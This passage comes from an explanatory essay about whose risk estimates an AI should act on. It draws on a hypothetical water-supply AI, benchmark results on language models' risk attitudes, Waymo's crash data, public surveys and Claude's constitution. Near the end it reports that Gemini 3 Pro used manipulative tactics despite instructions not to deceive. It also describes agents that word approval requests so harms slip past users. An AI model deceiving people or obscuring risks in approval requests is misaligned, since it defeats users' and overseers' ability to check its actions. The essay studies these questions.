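In the water town, however, the compromise gives the residents much less influence than it seems to. By the AI's original estimate, the filter is worth $1 a year to each resident. Doubling the weight of the risk to respect their caution raises that to $2, but the filter costs $100. When probabilities are this small, ordinary differences in caution rarely change the decision, so whoever supplies the probability usually determines it. Giving the residents a real say therefore takes more than asking how cautious they are.

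Separating estimates from attitudes to risk can also go wrong, because a person's caution may make up for her errors. Suppose a woman with *r*(*p*) = *p*² thinks the coin has a 71% chance of heads. She gives heads a weight of about 0.5, values the bet at 4.5 and takes it, as a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would. An AI that corrects her estimate but keeps her caution values the bet at 1.75 and refuses it. If she would still be this cautious once she knew the odds, the AI is right. But if she became cautious because her hunches had often been too hopeful, the AI has corrected the same error twice. The AI should therefore ask what she would choose at the correct odds, rather than assume that her attitude would stay the same.

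Some people's attitudes to risk depend on the quality of the evidence. Two water sources might both have an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, one based on decades of death records and the other on a new computer model. A resident may prefer the first because she dislikes not knowing the true odds, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. An AI that reduces each source to a single number would treat them as equal. To respect her attitude, it would also have to report how well the evidence supports each number.

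The compromise doesn't resolve disagreements within the town either. Even if everyone accepts the AI's probability, some residents will be more cautious than others, and they share one set of pipes. Following the most cautious reasonable resident would give that person a veto, while averaging everyone's attitude to risk would expose some people to more risk than they would accept for the money.

### How cautious are language models?

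A language model has some attitude to risk even if nobody chose it. In the gambles of *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which state the odds, most of the newest models were close to risk-neutral. Some were more cautious when choosing for a person. These are the sure amounts at which four models switched away from a gamble worth 10 tokens on average:

| Model | Choosing for itself | For a human | For another AI |
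|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The test offered only whole numbers of tokens, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. The extra caution on behalf of humans is a guess about people in general, because the models had no information about the person they were choosing for.

Higher stakes also made the leading models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's average value for a guaranteed payout when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from roughly zero to 8%. A company that tested a model only on small decisions could therefore misjudge how it would handle large ones.

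Newer models also take less account of what is at stake. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it chose a lower but certain return for a teachers' pension fund, partly because retired teachers could not easily recover from a shortfall. This choice may reflect how much the money matters to the teachers rather than caution itself. The study didn't try to separate the two.

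Other studies found more caution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments, and all were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between companies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. This may explain part of the difference, since the older models in the benchmark were also more cautious when they couldn't reason first. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of nine models usually took the sure option when it had the same average value as the gamble. A model that is nearly neutral towards risk could do the same, because even a slight preference for certainty is enough to choose between options of equal average value. The models showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

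Developers can change these attitudes. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) told small open models to be bold or cautious, and the models' scores on a financial questionnaire moved as instructed. Further training gave more stable and precise control. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to match preset levels of risk aversion closely. So a developer could probably give the water AI the residents' attitude to ordinary gambles. It is much less certain that this attitude would carry over to a 1 in 10 million chance of death, because the benchmark tested only 50-50 gambles, and people who are bold with money may be timid about their health.

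## What do AI systems do now?

Self-driving cars already act on their own estimates of the danger to strangers, as the water AI would with the residents. Most of the public is uneasy about this. Unlike the water AI, the cars have a safety record long enough to check.

### The cars' record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. They were in about 180 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been.

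Three serious crashes is a small count, so chance could have played a part. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also groups deaths with serious injuries, so these figures don't show how much less often its cars kill people.

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

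Waymo compares its cars with a group of human drivers that includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, because it wants to measure how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are now. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo instead of driving, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

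*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to get the mileage from Waymo, and it couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage.

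Waymo's crash record shows that its cars drive safely on these streets, which is most of what a pedestrian needs to know. The software's risk estimates could still be poorly calibrated, so that collisions it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance happen more or less often than that. For example, a car that overestimated every danger tenfold would brake too often but might hardly ever crash.

### Most people are still uneasy

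Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* found that in February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, and only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that American drivers became less comfortable with driverless taxis between 2019 and 2025, and that their most common worry was a malfunction.

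Waymo's cars have driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles with no recorded crash that killed or seriously injured anyone. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed in the first half of 2026 doubted that driverless cars were safe.

The national surveys measured people's comfort with self-driving cars, so they don't show whether the public misjudges the probability of a crash. Someone can be uncomfortable in a car that she knows rarely crashes. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. They may still think the cars are dangerous now. Asking people how many crashes they expect per million miles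 would show how much of the unease comes from a mistaken estimate.

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that, of 8,567 American adults, 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car and 22.0% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. Among people who had ridden in one, 72% were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of this gap must exist because nervous people don't book the ride.

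Three in four respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in the cars were about three times as likely as others to trust that AI-powered transport is more reliable, but they were just as likely to want communities to have a say. If the demand came mainly from fear of crashes, it should be weaker among people who trust the cars more. This is some evidence that people's claim to a say is separate from their estimate of the risk, as the couple in Chandler suggested when they complained that nobody had asked them.

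### How safe would be safe enough?

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three experiments on self-driving cars. In the first, they asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be for them to accept it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

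The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and respondents who rated their own driving higher demanded safer cars. Their demands make sense if their self-ratings are right, because a person who has 66% fewer accidents than average would have about one and a half times as many in a car only 50% safer than average.

The researchers may underestimate how many drivers are right to call themselves safer than average. If one driver in ten has 11 accidents and the other nine have one each, the average is two, and nine drivers in ten have half the average number. A second survey avoided this problem by asking people where they ranked among all drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile. Only half of all drivers can be in the safer half, so the typical respondent must have been overrating herself.

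In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also asked for less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

Distrust may be another part of the explanation. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in South Korea and China to rate how acceptable various road death rates would be. One group rated them for human drivers and another for self-driving cars. By comparing the rates that equal shares of each group accepted, they calculated that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In a further study, they told Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average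 safety of all human drivers. The students accepted less risk from the car because they trusted it less, not because it frightened them more. Some of them may not have believed that the car was as safe as they had been told.

The ratio is more believable than the rates used to calculate it. Half the Korean participants said they would accept a yearly death rate of about 1 in 100,000 from human drivers, but the actual rate was eight times that, and presumably most of them used the roads anyway.

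People may also mind a harm more when it is caused by something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine fails about half as often in total. Someone can choose the first without misreading the numbers if she considers a death caused by the vaccine much worse than one it fails to prevent.

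The standard that Liu and colleagues found, four to five times as safe, means 75–80% fewer deaths. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, so they meet that standard if it is applied to injuries. They are also safer than the median American thinks their own driving is. Many people are still uneasy, perhaps because they don't know the figures, don't believe them, or object to something else.

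British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. This is stricter than the average that Waymo uses. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents said they would use a car that was exactly that safe, 56.5% a slightly safer one, and three in four a much safer one. A car could therefore meet the legal standard without most people being willing to use it. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public views of the standard for the government, recommended more research on how to explain it.

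There is a strong argument for allowing self-driving cars before the public is satisfied with their safety. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But if only 11% of people would ride in such a car, most of those lives wouldn't be saved. So even a regulator who cared only about deaths and used only the statistics would have to consider what people believe.

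Most of these questions were about riding in the cars, which people can refuse to do. A pedestrian has no such choice, and how well she drives doesn't affect her risk. She is better off if the car is safer than whoever would otherwise be driving past, including drunk drivers, so Waymo's comparison with the average driver suits her well. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

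### How a car chooses its path

The part of the software that decides where a car goes next is called the motion planner. In a typical design, other software first locates the objects nearby and predicts several ways each might move, with a probability for each. The planner then generates many possible paths and gives each a cost:

Cost = (chance of a collision × the harm it would do) + cost of delay

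If a path could lead to several kinds of collision, the planner adds a term for each. It picks the path with the lowest cost, and repeats the process many times a second. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind it. If a second of delay costs one cent, the planner might compare these options:

| Option | Chance of hitting her | Harm if it does | Delay | Cost |
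|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 30 mph | 1 in 10 million | $2 million | None | $0.20 |
| Slow to 15 mph | 1 in 50 million | $200,000 | 3 seconds | $0.03 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | None | 25 seconds | $0.25 |

The car slows down. Other planners set a limit on risk instead. A limit of 1 in 20 million would rule out staying at 30 mph, and the car would take the faster of the other two options, which is the same choice in this case.

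The car estimates the probabilities and its designers choose the prices or the limit, without input from the pedestrian. If she thought a collision was a hundred times as likely as the car estimated, and the car used her figures, the costs would be $20, $0.43 and $0.25, so the car would stop. A car that used pedestrians' figures would hardly move on a busy street full of nervous people.

The car cannot ask her, but engineers are interested in how risky driving feels. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that passengers may not feel safe even on a collision-free path. It also cites evidence that the risk measures used in planning correlate with the risk people perceive. If so, driving in a way that lowers the planner's own risk estimate, such as giving a cyclist more room, will often reassure people too.

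Cutting in front of a slower car may be objectively safe, but the people in that car may feel in danger. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives this example, observes that existing work on motion planning ignores such differences, and proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user.

This would make the car more considerate, but the car would still act on its own estimate of the danger to a cyclist rather than defer to the cyclist's.

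Overconfidence near self-driving cars may become a bigger problem than fear of them. Batur and Pendyala found that about one in five Americans said they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than one with a human driver, and that people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so. If pedestrians step out more often because they trust the car to stop, predictions based on their past behavior will be too optimistic. The car then has to estimate what people believe about it to estimate the risk correctly.

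### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Developers shape a language model's behaviour mostly through training, not with a table of collision costs, and some publish a description of the behaviour they want. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote the one that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), and they expect to revise it.

Anthropic favours using Claude's own probabilities. It wants Claude's beliefs to be calibrated to the evidence, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. A Claude model that managed a town's water would therefore not adopt the residents' estimate of a risk just because it was theirs, or a regulator's assurance just because it was official. This is sensible when Claude's calibration can be tested, but no test could show that it is calibrated about a risk of 1 in 10 million.

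When a request could lead to harm, Claude is supposed to weigh the estimated probability of harm alongside other factors, including whether the people at risk have consented. If someone wants to do something legal that is very dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally respect their choice. For example, it should help a climber who asks for help planning a route without ropes, perhaps with a warning.

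Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming that refusing is always safe, since being unhelpful has downsides too. That counts against a policy of always taking the safer option. They ask Claude not to tell even white lies, which would rule out reassuring the town with an empty steel box.

### People outside the conversation

Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to the instructions of its principals, who include the businesses that build products with Claude and the people who use those products. It should consider the interests of third parties but needn't follow their instructions. In the water town, the company that runs the supply would be a principal, and most residents would be third parties.

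Claude would have to consider the residents' interests, but this doesn't determine whose risk estimate it should use to work them out. Claude estimates that the cheap water is almost perfectly safe, which would make it good for the residents, while they estimate that it will kill ten of them a year.

Consent doesn't resolve the difficulty. The frightened residents have refused the cheap source, which should count against opening it, but the constitution gives no rule for how much a refusal based on a mistake should count. The trusting residents have agreed to drink water they wrongly believe is safe. Courts have spent decades working out when a patient's mistaken agreement is valid, but the constitution leaves the equivalent question about third parties to Claude's judgement.

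Askell and colleagues deliberately leave this to judgement because they think strict rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. But they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes would be so harmful that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. A town's water supply seems to be such a case. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, so a specialised version of Claude built to run waterworks might follow different rules.

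In ordinary conversations, Claude often has to judge a third party's risk from the user's account. Suppose a man asks for help setting up beehives and mentions that his neighbour is "paranoid" about being stung. She may be exaggerating, or she may have a severe allergy that he doesn't know about. Claude can suggest that he ask her, but it can't hear her side unless he does. Its estimate of her risk may therefore omit the most important fact, even if it is well calibrated to what he has said.

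### Who can stop it

The constitution is clearer about who can stop Claude. It asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. If an appropriately authorised person tells Claude to stop an action, it shouldn't resist. Askell and colleagues want this because training is still imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it.

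Claude may also refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. If the company ordered it to open a source that Claude expected to kill ten people a year, Claude could decline and explain why. But it shouldn't sabotage the pump if an engineer then opened the valve by hand.

So people can overrule Claude's estimate more easily by stopping it than by making it act. This protects the residents if Claude is wrong about the cheap source and somebody stops the switch in time. But people could also die, for example if Claude were rightly adding disinfectant to a contaminated well and someone with authority ordered it to stop. Anthropic has accepted that risk for now because it can't yet tell reliably when a model's confidence is justified.

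A resident who shouts "stop" doesn't have this power. Under the constitution, oversight belongs to people with a recognised role, and it doesn't require Claude to obey every user. The residents could stop Claude only if the law or the company gave them a way to do so, such as the elected water board described earlier.

### Asking for approval

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks itself, for instance by running programs, sending messages or spending money. Many agents ask for their user's approval before certain actions and go ahead with the rest. The agent decides which actions are risky enough to mention, so the user decides only about those.

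Suppose an agent plans 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do serious harm. It asks the user to approve 50 of them, including 15 of the harmful ones, and the user rejects 14 of those 15. Six harmful actions go ahead, one that the user approved and five that the user never saw. Reading the requests more carefully could have prevented only the one the user approved.

Asking more often may not help. If the agent asks about 300 actions, including 19 of the harmful ones, the user may get bored and start clicking "yes". If she rejects only 12 of the 19, eight harmful actions go ahead, two more than before.

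Some agents ask for approval before any action on a fixed list, such as a payment or deletion, rather than relying on their own risk estimate at the time. But whoever wrote the list had to guess in advance which actions would be dangerous. The list might not include changing a number in a control panel, even if that number determines which reservoir supplies a town's drinking water.

The agent usually also writes the approval request. "Apply new supply settings?" and "Switch 10,000 people to unfiltered water?" could describe the same action, but a tired engineer might approve the first without checking further. Like a doctor, the agent should mention a risk it considers negligible if it knows the user cares about it.

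An approval request, however well written, goes to the wrong person when the action endangers someone other than the user. The engineer can accept responsibility for the switch, but he can't consent to it for the people who will drink the water. Approval requests protect users from their agents, but they protect other people only as far as the user knows and cares about them.

### Written rules and actual behaviour

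The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Waymo's crash figures, by contrast, show how its cars perform but not how its planner weighs a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time.

Instructions to a language model are weak evidence of what it will do. In the tests described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro still used some manipulative tactics after researchers told it not to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious when acting for a human than for itself, without being asked to be.

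Neither test involved a bystander who disagreed with the model about the odds, but one that did would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could give a model the same water decision many times, sometimes changing the contamination data and sometimes changing only what the residents believed. A model that acts on its own estimate would respond mainly to the data, while one that defers to the residents would respond mainly to their beliefs. The researcher would need to include both frightened and trusting towns, because a model that chose filters whenever it or the residents were worried could look deferential if tested only in frightened towns and independent if tested only in trusting ones.
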